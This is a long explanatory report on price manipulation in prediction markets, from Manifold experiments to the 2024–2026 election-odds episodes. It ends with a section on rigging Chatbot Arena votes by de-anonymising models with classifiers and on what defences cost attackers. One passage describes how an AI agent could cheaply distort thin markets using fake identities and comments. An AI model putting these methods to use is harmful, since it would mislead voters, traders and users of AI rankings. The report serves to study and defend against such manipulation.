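The 60-day figure is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about three to eight points, but that range excludes zero. Rasooly and Rozzi contrast this result with a well-known 2004 review by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, which found that manipulation hardly affected prices beyond a short transition.

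Prices recovered faster in some markets than in others. They reverted by 47 per cent in a week if the forecasting site Metaculus carried the same question, and by 23 per cent if it didn't. This fits the model, because a trader with an outside estimate has less need to learn from the price. Prices reverted by 33 per cent in markets with more traders than the median, and by 17 per cent in the rest. The difference was largest for recent trading. Prices reverted by about 51 per cent in markets that had been active in the previous 24 hours, and by 19 per cent in the others. The researchers didn't assign these features at random, so busy markets may differ in other ways too. The Metaculus comparison could also be due to chance.

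The low stakes may explain much of the persistence, and it is perhaps surprising that anyone reversed the shocks at all. In a market at 50 per cent, reversing even the most expensive shock the rules allowed would have earned less than ten cents in expected profit.

Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate what a determined manipulator could do, because they traded only once in each market and always by the same amount. A manipulator could trade repeatedly, vary the size of the trades, and post comments arguing for the new price. They also suspect that a much larger shock would be less persistent, because other traders wouldn't find it credible.

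Hanson and Oprea's claim is about markets where traders expect manipulators and do more research because of them. Nobody on Manifold had been told to expect a manipulator, so the experiment doesn't refute that claim.

### Whether larger markets recover faster

In September 2024, Manifold announced a second kind of market, with a currency that users could exchange for dollars at close to one for one. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of these markets, moving prices up or down by four points. The trades cost $15.72 on average and $1,729 in total. Prices again moved part of the way back, and on each of the six days with full data they were still higher in the markets pushed up than in those pushed down. Among markets with recent trading, prices reverted by 43 per cent, close to the 51 per cent in the first experiment. Changing the currency made no clear difference, but the markets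 were still small, averaging 14 traders when the researchers placed their bets.

Theory doesn't settle whether price shocks would last longer in larger markets. Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a shock of a given size would last longer in a very valuable market, because undoing it takes more money and because a huge trade looks more like inside knowledge. But the reward for correcting an error also grows with the market. With reserves of a million dollars' worth of shares on each side instead of a thousand, correcting a five-point error earns about $5,000, and professionals will look for that.

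Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, obtained the trading records of TradeSports, an online exchange whose main market on the 2004 US presidential election attracted more than $15 million in trades. On 15 October 2004, a single trader's sales drove the price of a Bush victory from 54 to 10 in three minutes, but within another few minutes the price was statistically back to normal. In an earlier attack, the price fell 13 points over a quarter of an hour, then took about 45 minutes to recover.

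During the 2000 presidential election, Rhode and Strumpf also placed their own random bets on the Iowa Electronic Market, an academic exchange. The bets came to about 2 per cent of all trading, and prices typically recovered in a few hours. The exchange ran two markets that both depended on the candidates' vote shares, so when the researchers attacked only one, traders could see a sound price in the other, much as some Manifold traders could consult Metaculus forecasts.

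The Iowa trial involved only 15 bets, according to Rasooly and Rozzi, so it could easily have missed a small lasting effect. The TradeSports attacks show that traders in a busy market quickly reverse an absurd price, but a 44-point crash in Bush's price with no news behind it is very easy to notice. It is unclear from these attacks what would have happened if the same trader had nudged the price from 54 to 50 and held it there.

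The October attack may have succeeded in another way, because it received wide press coverage for an investment of only about $20,000. A full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* would have cost $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf count this as a possible success for someone who wanted to create momentum for John Kerry. However, the *Journal* and *Time* also publicised TradeSports' statement that one investor had caused the drop, so many readers may have learned about the manipulation rather than Kerry's prospects.

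In an older experiment, reported in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Colin Camerer tested whether other people would follow a large bet. He placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on racehorses and then cancelled them. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew slightly more money to the chosen horses, but the net effect was close to zero. Some people seem to have followed the bets, and others didn't. Racetrack odds reflect how much money is on each horse, so cancelling a bet removes its direct effect without anyone having to correct the odds. The seemingly faster recovery than in later experiments therefore doesn't show how quickly people correct a distorted price.

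### Well-funded manipulators in laboratories and simulations

In a laboratory market, researchers know the asset's true value and can pay some traders to distort its price. Hanson, Oprea and Porter did this in a 2006 study, which *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) summarises. Some traders earned a bonus that rose with the median price, and everyone knew which way they would push it. The other traders allowed for this, and the manipulation had no effect.

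In a follow-up, *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who couldn't trade and had to guess the asset's value from its price. They paid some traders according to how many observers guessed a particular value. These traders tried to move the price towards that value, but the observers' forecasts were as accurate as when no traders were paid this way.

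The manipulators in both studies bore their own trading losses, so pushing prices hard was expensive. Deck and colleagues tested a manipulator for whom trading losses didn't matter. This manipulator knew the true outcome, held a third of all the money in the market, and earned more the worse the forecasters invested. A government or a terrorist group is in a similar position, because a few thousand dollars is trivial to it next to the decision at stake.

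The manipulators succeeded in distorting prices. The correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the traders' information was 0.02 with manipulators, compared with 0.69 and 0.59 in two versions of the market without them. The forecasters' predictions also got worse, and those of inexperienced forecasters were negatively correlated with the truth. Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulators, and the result comes from a single session of 20 trading periods. Still, it shows that a market's ability to correct itself depends on whether the manipulators or the other traders have more money to lose.

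Prices in laboratory markets can be uninformative even when no one manipulates them. In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020) failed to replicate an earlier demonstration that markets pool scattered information. They did observe pooling after changing the design, and concluded that it is "fragile". Manipulation is harder to detect if the price was not very accurate to begin with.

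In a simulation, researchers can vary the manipulator's wealth and the other traders' habits separately. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, built an artificial election market whose bettors differ in budget, expertise and willingness to change their minds. They added a "whale", a bettor with far more money than the rest and a mistaken view of the outcome. The whale shifted the price roughly in proportion to its share of all the money multiplied by the size of its error. A whale with a fifth of the money and an error of 20 points would move the price about as much as one with two-fifths of the money and an error of 10 points.

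The market usually recovered quickly, but the distortion was larger and lasted longer if the other bettors followed the price or learned slowly. In some cases the price swung back and forth before settling.

The model assumes that each ordinary bettor receives a new, slightly noisy signal of the true state of the race at every step, which makes recovery easier than it might be in practice. In the standard setting, bettors keep only about 30 per cent of their previous estimate at each step and take the rest from the new signal, so less than 3 per cent of a mistaken belief survives three steps. If they kept 90 per cent, 73 per cent would survive. A heavily polled election may be like the first case. Whether a minister will resign by June is closer to the second, because there may be no news for weeks, and a false price has much longer to affect what bettors believe.

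### Ignoring a sound price

People who suspect manipulation may discount a correct price. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, measured this in sessions with eight traders and four "managers". One of three states of the world was true. Each trader knew one state that was false, and together they had enough information to identify the true one. After watching the trading, the managers voted for a policy that fitted one of the states or for the status quo. The right policy earned them 400 points, a wrong one lost them 400, and the status quo earned them 100 whichever state was true.

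In some rounds, two of the traders stood to gain if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half of the sessions, the experimenters announced whether these manipulators were present. In the other half, managers knew only that there was a 50% chance that they were present.

| | Managers knew | Managers could only suspect |
|---|---|---|
| **No manipulators present** | | |
| Highest price was on the true state | 93% | 95% |
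| Votes that followed the highest price | 89% | 76% |
| **Manipulators present** | | |
| Highest price was on the true state | 75% | 68% |
| Votes that followed the highest price | 59% | 58% |

In rounds without manipulators (the right-hand figures), the price was right 95 per cent of the time, but the managers followed it in only about three-quarters of their votes. If each vote had decided the outcome, they would have earned 237 points on average, compared with 374 if they had always followed the highest price. Suspicion alone therefore reduced their potential earnings by more than a third.

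With manipulators present, the managers earned less than the 100 points they could have had by ignoring the market. Many voted for a policy that the prices suggested was wrong, apparently trying to outguess the manipulators. Caution can't explain the low earnings, because a cautious manager would have chosen the status quo. When managers knew that manipulators were present, 30 per cent of their votes went against the market. Yet the highest price identified the true state in 14 of the 15 rounds where it was at least four times the next highest.

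This doesn't mean people should always trust the price. In the rounds with manipulators, keeping the status quo would have paid more than following the market in five of the 14 sessions. Choo and colleagues had also designed their market so that prices would be reliable without manipulation, and many real market prices aren't. But the result suggests that someone who dislikes what an accurate market implies could cheaply discredit the price by persuading decision-makers that somebody else has manipulated it.

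### What AI traders would change

AI can save a manipulator the work of finding thin markets, where a small trade moves the price, and of placing trades in all of them, though it doesn't reduce the trading losses. Rasooly and Rozzi shifted roughly 545 prices by five points each, which can't have cost more than about $1,100 under their spending limit. An AI agent could look for such markets continually, trade again as each distortion faded, and write supporting comments. It could also split a purchase among fake identities, so that one manipulator looked like a dozen people who had independently reached the same view. That would make the trade harder to recognise as uninformed.

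For traders who correct prices, automation mainly lowers the cost of research. Suppose a Manifold market has $10 worth of shares on each side and the correct price is 50 per cent. If studying the question takes a dollar's worth of a person's time, a trader profits from correcting the price only when it is off by at least about 21 points. If a program can do the analysis for one cent, that threshold falls to just over two points. Cheaper analysis could therefore lead traders to correct many of the small distortions that lasted for weeks in the experiment.

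Automated traders don't necessarily correct a distorted price quickly. Rasooly and Rozzi note that bots looking for mispriced contracts did a large portion of the trading on Manifold, yet most of each price shock remained after the first week. A bot that reacts quickly to price movements can't correct a plausible five-point error unless it also has a good estimate of the event's probability. The bots on Manifold dated from 2023 and 2024, and bots built on today's models should be much better at making such estimates.

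In a laboratory study by Veiga and Vorsatz, described by Deck and colleagues, a simple robot traded alongside humans, buying early and selling late regardless of the asset's value. When the asset had a low value and some of the humans knew it, the robot could raise the average price, though it had no significant effect on the final price. The robot also made a profit, while the human traders lost money. A manipulator who sells before the price falls back can therefore leave the losses to others, contrary to the usual assumption that the manipulator pays for the distortion.

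AI correctors could also make a market more fragile if their estimates are too similar. A hundred programs built on the same model may make the same mistaken estimate, and a manipulator with access to the model can find out that estimate in advance. The programs may also rely too heavily on the market price. When the Music Lab experiment was repeated with language models, popularity counts shifted the models' choices several times as much as they had shifted people's. If AI traders treated market prices in the same way, they would preserve a false price instead of correcting it. Their operators could reduce this risk by having each program estimate the probability before it sees the price.

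### Caps, deeper reserves and slower prices

Smart and colleagues suggest limiting the size of individual trades or a bettor's total budget. They point out that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges with strict limits, such as the $3,500 per market that PredictIt allowed in 2025, while newer platforms allow some positions worth millions. But limits also restrict informed traders who want to correct a price, and someone with enough fake identities can get around them.

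Larger reserves make an automated market maker's price harder to move. Doubling them doubles both the manipulator's expected loss and the reward for correcting the price. But whoever provides the reserves may lose much of them to well-informed traders. If a market maker starts with 1,000 units, traders move the price from 50 to 90 per cent, and the event happens, only 333 units are left. On exchanges without a market maker, the cost of moving a price depends on how many orders are waiting near the current price.

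Newspapers and websites that quote a price could use its average over the past day. A crash of 44 points that lasted five minutes would change that average by only 0.15 points. Averaging would not remove distortions that last for weeks, like those on Manifold, and it makes the quoted price slower to reflect real news.

Readers can also use information other than the last price, such as offers still waiting to be filled. Deck and colleagues found that the manipulators in their experiment mainly distorted completed trades, while unfilled offers remained informative. In the sessions without manipulators, the forecasters who earned most used both the offers and the price. A site could display unfilled offers alongside an independent forecast of the same event, which would give traders a reason to question a false price and help everyone else keep trusting an accurate one.

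## Election odds on Polymarket and Kalshi from 2024 to 2026

In a real election market, outsiders see only the trades and have to guess the motive, unlike in an experiment, where the researchers who push the price know why they did it.

People bet on presidential elections before scientific polls existed. Between 1896 and 1924, three New York newspapers printed betting odds almost daily in the last weeks of five presidential races, according to KUNC (2012). Rhode and Strumpf report that people bet $158 million (in 2000 dollars) on the 1916 race, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party operatives bet openly, and rivals often accused them of placing large or fictitious bets to make a candidate look stronger. After such bets, prices returned to near their earlier level within days.

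Before Berlin's 1999 state election, the local headquarters of the Free Democrats, a German party, emailed members asking them to buy the party's contracts in a small election market. A newspaper printed the market's prices every day, and the email said many citizens took them for poll results. The newsletter Free Systems reproduces the email in *When Predictions Become News*. Its author discloses consulting income from an investor in Kalshi.

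The best-documented suspected manipulator is a trader on Intrade, the largest exchange for betting on the 2012 US presidential election. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) found that this trader placed more than a third of all bets on Mitt Romney to win, and lost $6.9 million. The trader held Romney's price up with large standing orders. If someone offers to buy a million contracts at 30 cents, the price can't fall below 30 cents until other people have sold them the whole million. On election day, these orders kept Intrade's prices still for hours while prices on a rival exchange, Betfair, moved sharply. The trader withdrew them just as voting ended in the last swing state, and Intrade's price immediately jumped to match Betfair's.

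Rothschild and Sethi think the trader may have wanted to boost Romney's fundraising, morale and turnout. According to Business Insider, they draw no firm conclusion, because the trader could also have been hedging or have thought Romney was underpriced. The trader withdrew the orders when the price could no longer affect many votes, which fits manipulation, but a sincere bettor who had just lost hope would have withdrawn them too.

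### The $30 million bet on Trump

In October 2024, a few large accounts on Polymarket bet about $30 million on Donald Trump. The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets* (2024) reports that one French national was behind four accounts that spent more than $45 million. The price of a Trump contract was about 50 cents after the September debate and 64 cents on 25 October.

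It is hard to say how much of that rise the trader caused. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, used the site's public trading records to estimate how strongly purchases moved the price *p*:

change in ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = λ × net purchases in millions of dollars.

A higher λ means the price is easier to move. λ reached 0.518 in the market's early months, when $1 million of net purchases would have moved a price of 50 cents by about 13 points. It fell to about 0.04 after September and to about 0.01 by October, when the same $1 million would have moved the price by a quarter of a point.

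With λ between 0.01 and 0.04, $30 million of net purchases would raise a 50-cent price to between 57 and 77 cents. The actual rise is within that range, so the trader could have caused all of it or only about half. Tsang and Yang found new money flowing into contracts on Kamala Harris at the same time, and these bets against the trader would have reduced the effect. Trump's price was 61 cents on Kalshi and 59 on PredictIt, so the trader may have added only a few points to Polymarket's price, unless traders on the other sites were copying it.

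Polymarket investigated, found no sign of attempted manipulation, and said the trader was betting on personal views of the election. The trader had also commissioned private polls, which suggests an effort to predict the result correctly. Polymarket had an interest in finding no manipulation, but nobody has produced evidence against its conclusion. Trump's victory made the bets profitable but doesn't show why the trader placed them.

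A large sincere bet is hard to tell from a manipulative one because both can consist of the same orders. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the bet wins costs 60 cents. A bettor who puts the probability at 75 per cent expects to gain 15 cents on each contract. A manipulator who puts it at 50 per cent expects to lose 10 cents and treats the loss as an advertising cost. Either might use several accounts, the sincere bettor to hide his plans from sellers who would raise their prices, and the manipulator to look like a crowd.

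The pace of buying is a better clue, since a sincere buyer wants a low price and has reason to buy slowly, while someone who wants a headline may prefer to buy all at once. But a fast purchase can also be a mistake. On 25 October, another Polymarket user spent $3 million at once and briefly bought every contract on offer, paying 99.7 cents for some that could earn at most 0.3 per cent. The price soon returned to 64 cents, and the user split later bets into small pieces, which suggests the large purchase was an error.

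### Markets that $100 can move

The presidential race was by far the busiest market on Polymarket. *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), by the non-profit research group Anti-Corruption Data Collective, examined 7,466 markets on that year's congressional elections on Kalshi and Polymarket's two platforms. By 10 August, people had bet $133 million on these markets, and there had been some trading on 460 of the 470 seats, but on Kalshi 95 per cent of the money was in 50 races.

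Most of the other markets were thinly traded. A $100 trade would move the price by five cents or more in 69 per cent of the markets with less than $10,000 in trading and a current order book (the list of offers waiting for a taker). The Anti-Corruption Data Collective also gives a figure of 87 per cent, but defines it in two ways. In its briefing, the figure is the share of markets with under $10,000 in trading, while in its announcement, *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), it also includes busier markets with very few traders.

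On Polymarket, the only platform with public wallet data, the top 1 per cent of 39,820 wallets accounted for 68 per cent of trading volume. Ten wallets accounted for 17 per cent and had bet on 426 seats. Even fewer people may have been trading through these wallets, because one person can own several.

But concentration alone is weak evidence of manipulation. On Intrade in 2012, the top 1 per cent of accounts had a nearly identical share, 67 per cent. The busiest of them made its money from small price discrepancies and rarely held a bet on either candidate. A trader who constantly buys and sells can dominate the volume without pushing the price in any direction.

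### Nine seconds in Los Angeles

Kalshi gives a very different account of manipulation. A trader bet more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt, a Republican former reality TV star, in a market on the June 2026 primary for mayor of Los Angeles. Kalshi's own study found that the money moved the odds for only nine seconds, according to Michigan Public.

| Trades | Money | Effect on the price | How long it lasted |
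|---|---|---|---|
| Romney orders on Intrade, 2012 | $6.9 million lost over the campaign | Held still while Betfair's moved | Several hours on election day |
| Mistaken order on Polymarket, 2024 | $3 million | From about 64 cents to 99.7 | Quickly reversed |
| Pratt bet on Kalshi, 2026 | Over $1 million | Size not reported | Nine seconds |
| Hypothetical trade in a small congressional market, 2026 | $100 | Five cents or more in 69% of markets tested | Not measured |

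Kalshi's account and the $100 finding can both be true, because they describe very different markets. A price is harder to move when more offers are waiting near it and more traders are ready to add to them. In an example from Free Systems, raising the price of a Kalshi contract on JD Vance winning the 2028 presidential election from 30 to 33 cents one December afternoon would have cost just over $30,000, while a contract on that year's Ohio Senate race would have been much cheaper to move. The Los Angeles race was closer to the Vance case. The morning after the primary, Kalshi's contract on the eventual winner had $51 million in trading, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Markets See Bass-Pratt Runoff Taking Shape For Los Angeles Mayor*.

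The $100 test measures how far a price would jump, while Kalshi's study measures how long one jump lasted. In a thin market, a false price may last much longer than nine seconds, as most of the random shocks on Manifold did. Busy markets aren't entirely safe either, since the Romney trader held a price for hours by leaving orders in place. Kalshi also chose which trade to publicise, and one quick recovery doesn't show how often its markets recover.

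A price that is hard to move can still be wrong. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* describes a study of 2024 markets, which found that 93 per cent of those on PredictIt predicted outcomes better than chance, compared with 78 per cent on Kalshi and 67 per cent on Polymarket. PredictIt did best even though it limits how much each person can bet. The exchanges don't list the same questions, so the comparison is rough.

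### Falling odds as evidence of fraud

The top two candidates in the Los Angeles primary advanced to a November runoff. Just before the vote, Pratt's odds of being one of them were 78 per cent on Kalshi, although he was third in the largest polls of likely voters. He was second in the early count, behind Mayor Karen Bass. By Friday his odds had fallen to 23 per cent, even though he still led the progressive Nithya Raman by about 33,000 votes. On Sunday they were at 1 per cent, and he was still slightly ahead of Raman.

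To someone who expects the leader in the count to be the favourite, this looks suspicious. But California counts many postal ballots late, and these tend to favour Democrats, which Pearl (2026), in *Kalshi Asks Influencers to Take Down Sponsored Conspiracy Posts*, says locals call a "red mirage". The published counts explain the odds fairly well:

| | Share of votes counted | Pratt | Raman |
|---|---|---|---|
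| Wednesday | 63% | 30.4% | 22.3% |
| Sunday | 78% | 27.3% | 26.2% |
| Ballots counted in between (calculated) | 15% | about 14% | about 43% |

Raman needed to win the remaining ballots by about four points to overtake Pratt, and she had won the most recent ones by nearly 30. The four-point figure is approximate because the share of ballots counted is an estimate. Still, traders had good reason to give Pratt little chance of finishing second, and the Associated Press called second place for Raman on Monday.

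Some influencers presented the falling odds as evidence that officials were stealing the election. Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026) describes one with half a million followers who reshared a Polymarket graph of Pratt's odds and wrote that officials were counting votes "until SPENCER LOSES". Another wrote above a Kalshi post, asking whether California was cheating. Both posts carried the label "paid partnership", because the companies pay influencers to promote their odds.

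Kalshi asked its influencers to delete such posts, and Polymarket withdrew its sponsorship from some. By October, Kalshi had told its partners in writing not to question official results, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026). The price correctly followed the count, but people used it as evidence for a false story, so defences against manipulation would not have helped.

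### How odds reach people who never trade

Polymarket and Kalshi both have partnerships with prominent news organisations, including one between Kalshi and CNN, and publish "projections" of races on social media. Semafor's *Kalshi asks paid influencers to delete posts on LA mayoral election* reports that they have enlisted hundreds of influencers. Two former employees told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that the pay was up to $500 a post. Candidates also advertise their odds. Eric Swalwell posted a Kalshi chart that showed him leading while he was running for governor of California, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions*.

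Social media can also move the odds. On the afternoon of Virginia's November 2025 election, prices in the attorney general race swung towards the Democrat, Jay Jones, before polls closed. Free Systems' *Inside the Markets Aggregating Political Reality* traces the change to posts on X about turnout. Popular accounts then announced the swing as breaking news, which drew in more traders. Anyone who saw both the turnout posts and the new price might have counted them as two pieces of evidence, although the price had moved because of the posts.

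The turnout posts may have been accurate, but a campaign could start the same chain of events with false ones. Traders who believed them would then move the price with their own money.

### What readers make of a win probability

Readers can easily mistake a win probability for a share of the vote. Suppose a candidate leads by four points, 52 to 48, and the error in the forecast lead has a standard deviation of four points. The candidate then has about an 84 per cent chance of winning. Someone who reads 84 as a vote share will expect a landslide instead of a fairly close race. If the lead halves to two points, the probability drops to 69 per cent, and the same reader will think support has collapsed.

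Westwood, Messing and Lelkes tested how people read election forecasts in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). They showed Americans a hypothetical race as a projected vote share, a win probability or both. The win probability made people more certain of the outcome, and many confused the two numbers. In a separate game where voting cost money, people voted less often when one side's win probability was high. Differences in projected vote share had no such effect.

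Real voters may not respond as strongly as players in a game with small stakes. Before the rerun of a tied Massachusetts legislative race, Enos and Fowler told a random selection of voters how close the first vote had been. According to Free Systems, this barely changed turnout. The experiment tested a message about closeness rather than a win probability, so it doesn't directly contradict the game. But together with the earlier field experiments on polls, it suggests that a distorted price would change what people expect more than whether they vote.

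An event with a 78 per cent chance fails to happen about one time in five, so among hundreds of fair elections some clear favourites will lose. People who took the odds as a settled outcome may see each of those losses as suspicious.

### Wash trading and automated wallets

Readers often judge whether to trust a price by the market's trading volume, but traders can fake that too. In wash trading, someone repeatedly buys and sells the same contracts, in effect trading with themselves, to make a market look busy. In October 2024, the research firm Chaos Labs estimated that wash trading made up about a third of the volume in Polymarket's presidential market (Schwartz, 2024, *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning*).

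Polymarket's displayed total was also too high because it counted every contract as $1, even one that cost a cent. A second firm, Inca Digital, estimated the true volume at $1.75 billion instead of the displayed $2.7 billion. Subtracting a third for wash trading would leave about $1.2 billion, less than half the displayed figure.

The wash traders may have had no interest in the election and may have been trying to earn tokens, which crypto platforms sometimes give to active users. Polymarket had reportedly considered issuing a token. Wash trades don't necessarily change the price, but they inflate trading volume, which makes the price look harder to move than it is.

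Other traders may distort the odds to win a different bet. In September 2024, Polymarket users alleged that wealthy traders had moved the price in the main presidential market to win a $4 million side market on what that price would be, according to Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* If they did, people following the election saw distorted odds as a side effect.

Automated trading was already happening in 2012, when more than half of the bets placed by Intrade's busiest account were offset within the same millisecond. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective couldn't tell whether Polymarket's ten largest wallets in 2026 belonged to skilled forecasters, rich gamblers or bots. There is no public evidence that an AI agent manipulated the odds in any of these episodes.

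Thin markets would be the obvious target for an AI agent trying to distort prices. If a $100 bet moves a price evenly from 40 to 45 cents, it buys about 235 contracts at an average of 42.5 cents each. If the true probability was 40%, the expected loss is only about $6. An agent could do this in a thousand markets for an expected loss of about $6,000, though it would need $100,000 to place the bets.

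### Surveillance and regulation

The enforcement cases that have drawn attention mostly concern insider trading. Kalshi banned former congressman George Santos for life, alleging insider trading in bets on whether he would attend the State of the Union address (Scripps News, *Kalshi bans ex-Congressman George Santos for life, alleging insider trading*, 2026). In October 2026, Kalshi was examining small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026). Federal regulators were investigating former congressman Adam Kinzinger for trading on a pardon he received, according to Cohen's *Federal regulator probing Trump critic Adam Kinzinger* (2026).

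Insider trading is unfair to other traders, but it usually moves a price towards the truth, so catching insiders does little to protect readers from false odds. Insiders are also easier to spot because they win bets placed at suspicious moments, while a manipulator who loses money looks like any other losing gambler. *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (Ledgerwood, Li and Orlov, 2026) describes a bet of just over $30,000 that Venezuela's president would soon be out of office. Someone placed it hours before the president was captured and received more than $400,000.

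Identity checks would help investigators connect accounts. Polymarket's US app requires them, but its more popular overseas platform lets people trade anonymously with cryptocurrency.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator, tried to stop Kalshi from listing election markets, but Kalshi won in court in 2024. The CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025 under new leadership. In June 2026 it proposed a rule that excludes elections from its definition of gaming, so the rule would not prohibit election markets as gaming. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) notes concerns that the CFTC's support for these markets may understate the risk of manipulation, including by people who trade to influence perceptions.

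Some states are challenging the companies under gambling law instead. *Utah Wants Millions From 'Back-Alley Gambling Den' Kalshi* (Gil, 2026) reports that Utah sued Kalshi in October 2026 and asked a court to block it from taking bets in the state. A state ban would reduce betting there, but residents would still see the odds on television and social media.

Free Systems proposes that regulators state explicitly that distorting an election price to sway opinion is illegal market manipulation. It also suggests disclosure rules or bans for campaigns, since buying contracts to improve a candidate's odds is in effect political spending. Enforcing either would still require evidence of motive. Regulators may be able to obtain private messages, and an email like the one from Berlin would prove motive.

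### Depth, averages and comparisons

News organisations could refuse to quote odds from thin markets, as Free Systems recommends. They would need to base the minimum for quoting a market on the orders waiting near the current price, because wash trading can inflate trading volume. They could also print this depth beside the odds in plain terms, such as "42 per cent; a $100 bet would move this to 47".

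Free Systems also recommends quoting an average price, weighted by time or volume, instead of the last trade. Weighting by volume gives the most influence to whoever trades most. Suppose a contract trades at 40 cents for an hour, except for nine seconds at 60. The time-weighted average is 40.05 cents. But if a manipulator buys a million contracts during those nine seconds and everyone else trades 50,000 in the rest of the hour, the volume-weighted average is about 59 cents.

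The Romney trader held the price for hours with standing orders that would have looked like depth, so neither an average price nor a display of depth would have exposed the trader. Showing how many separate traders had placed the orders might have raised doubts, at least on an exchange that checks identities.

Betfair's price showed that something was wrong. Quoting several exchanges side by side would let readers notice such a gap, though a gap doesn't necessarily mean manipulation. In the 2024 study that Good Authority describes, prices for identical contracts often differed between exchanges, and opportunities to profit from the differences peaked in the last two weeks before the election.

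## Defending a vote count on Chatbot Arena and Community Notes

Comparing exchanges can warn readers that a price may be false, but it doesn't correct the price. An organisation that counts votes can look for false votes and remove them, or change how it counts so that they have less effect. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, mostly looks for false votes. Community Notes, which adds corrections to misleading posts on X, relies mainly on an unusual way of counting. Voting is free on both, so neither can require a verified purchase as a shopping site can.

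### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models picked at random. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals which model wrote each one.

A high ranking is valuable to an AI company. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies treat these rankings as credible. Arena is now a business that sells detailed evaluations to the companies it ranks. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

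Arena can't simply rank models by how often they win, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)).

Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead wins 64 per cent of the time. Arena finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes.

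Scores near the top are very close. Hays and colleagues report that the first-placed model beat the twentieth only 58 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 56 points, or about three per place. A model that had won half of its 10,000 votes against evenly matched opponents would gain about three points from another 86 wins. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing as few as 0.003 per cent of the votes could change the order at the top, if they were exactly the right ones.

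### Recognising an anonymous model

Arena's oldest defence is to hide the models' names, since voters can't favour a model if they don't know which answer it wrote. Models usually answer when a voter asks "Who are you?", but Arena discards votes where a model gives its name.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found a way around this that doesn't require the model to reveal its identity. They sent the same prompts to 22 models many times and trained a simple classifier on how often each word appeared in the answers. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier could tell most models from the others more than 95 per cent of the time. Even answer length alone identified models better than chance. Collecting the answers and training the classifier cost about $440. A company promoting its own model wouldn't need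 the classifier, because it could log everything the model writes and check whether an answer on Chatbot Arena matches.

They then simulated an attack on a copy of the leaderboard with about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be one of the two being compared, which happened in roughly one match in 65.

| Move on the simulated leaderboard | False votes | Prompts the attacker had to send |
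|---|---|---|
| 2nd place to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th place to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Most of those prompts produce no vote. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can use them. If the target is just behind a rival, the attacker can vote for a third model when it faces that rival. This lowers the rival's score, so the target can overtake it without having been in the matchup. Because the formula fits all the scores together, a vote on any pair can shift any model's score at least slightly.

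With 20,000 rigged votes, this method moved a target up by about ten places on average, compared with about four for an attacker who voted only on the target's own matches. The target still rose five or six places when it never appeared in the matches the attacker voted on. Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but their main results use 20,000, or just over 1 per cent of the votes on the board.

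These attacks all took place on copies of the data. Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on defences, and Arena told them it knew of no attempt to rig the real leaderboard.

### What logins, limits and anomaly tests add

Huang and colleagues break the cost of an attack into three parts:

cost = (accounts needed × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + classifier.

Requiring people to log in raises the price of each account an attacker uses, and limiting each account's activity raises the number of accounts the attacker needs. Moving a model from fifth place to first takes 206,000 prompts. If the site blocked each account after 100 prompts, and a phone-verified account cost 26 cents, the average US price of a verification, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts, at a total price of about $536.

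| Defence | Extra cost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| None (classifier only) | $440 |
| Phone-verified accounts limited to 100 prompts each | $536 |
| A CAPTCHA with every prompt, at 70 cents per thousand | $144 |
| Ignoring votes on any prompt that someone has used before | $453,000 |

The last figure is so high because Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker has to train a new classifier for every prompt, at about $2.20 each. But Min and colleagues trained a single classifier that also worked on prompts it hadn't seen. It picked the right model out of 25 about 79 per cent of the time. That is probably accurate enough, since their attack still gained four to six places when the attacker couldn't identify the models in half of the matches. Requiring new prompts may therefore add little to the cost of an attack, especially since a language model can now write any number of them.

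Even with logins, limits and CAPTCHAs in place, climbing to first place would cost only about $1,100, which is trivial for a company whose revenue may depend on its rank. Proof of personhood would make each account much more expensive.

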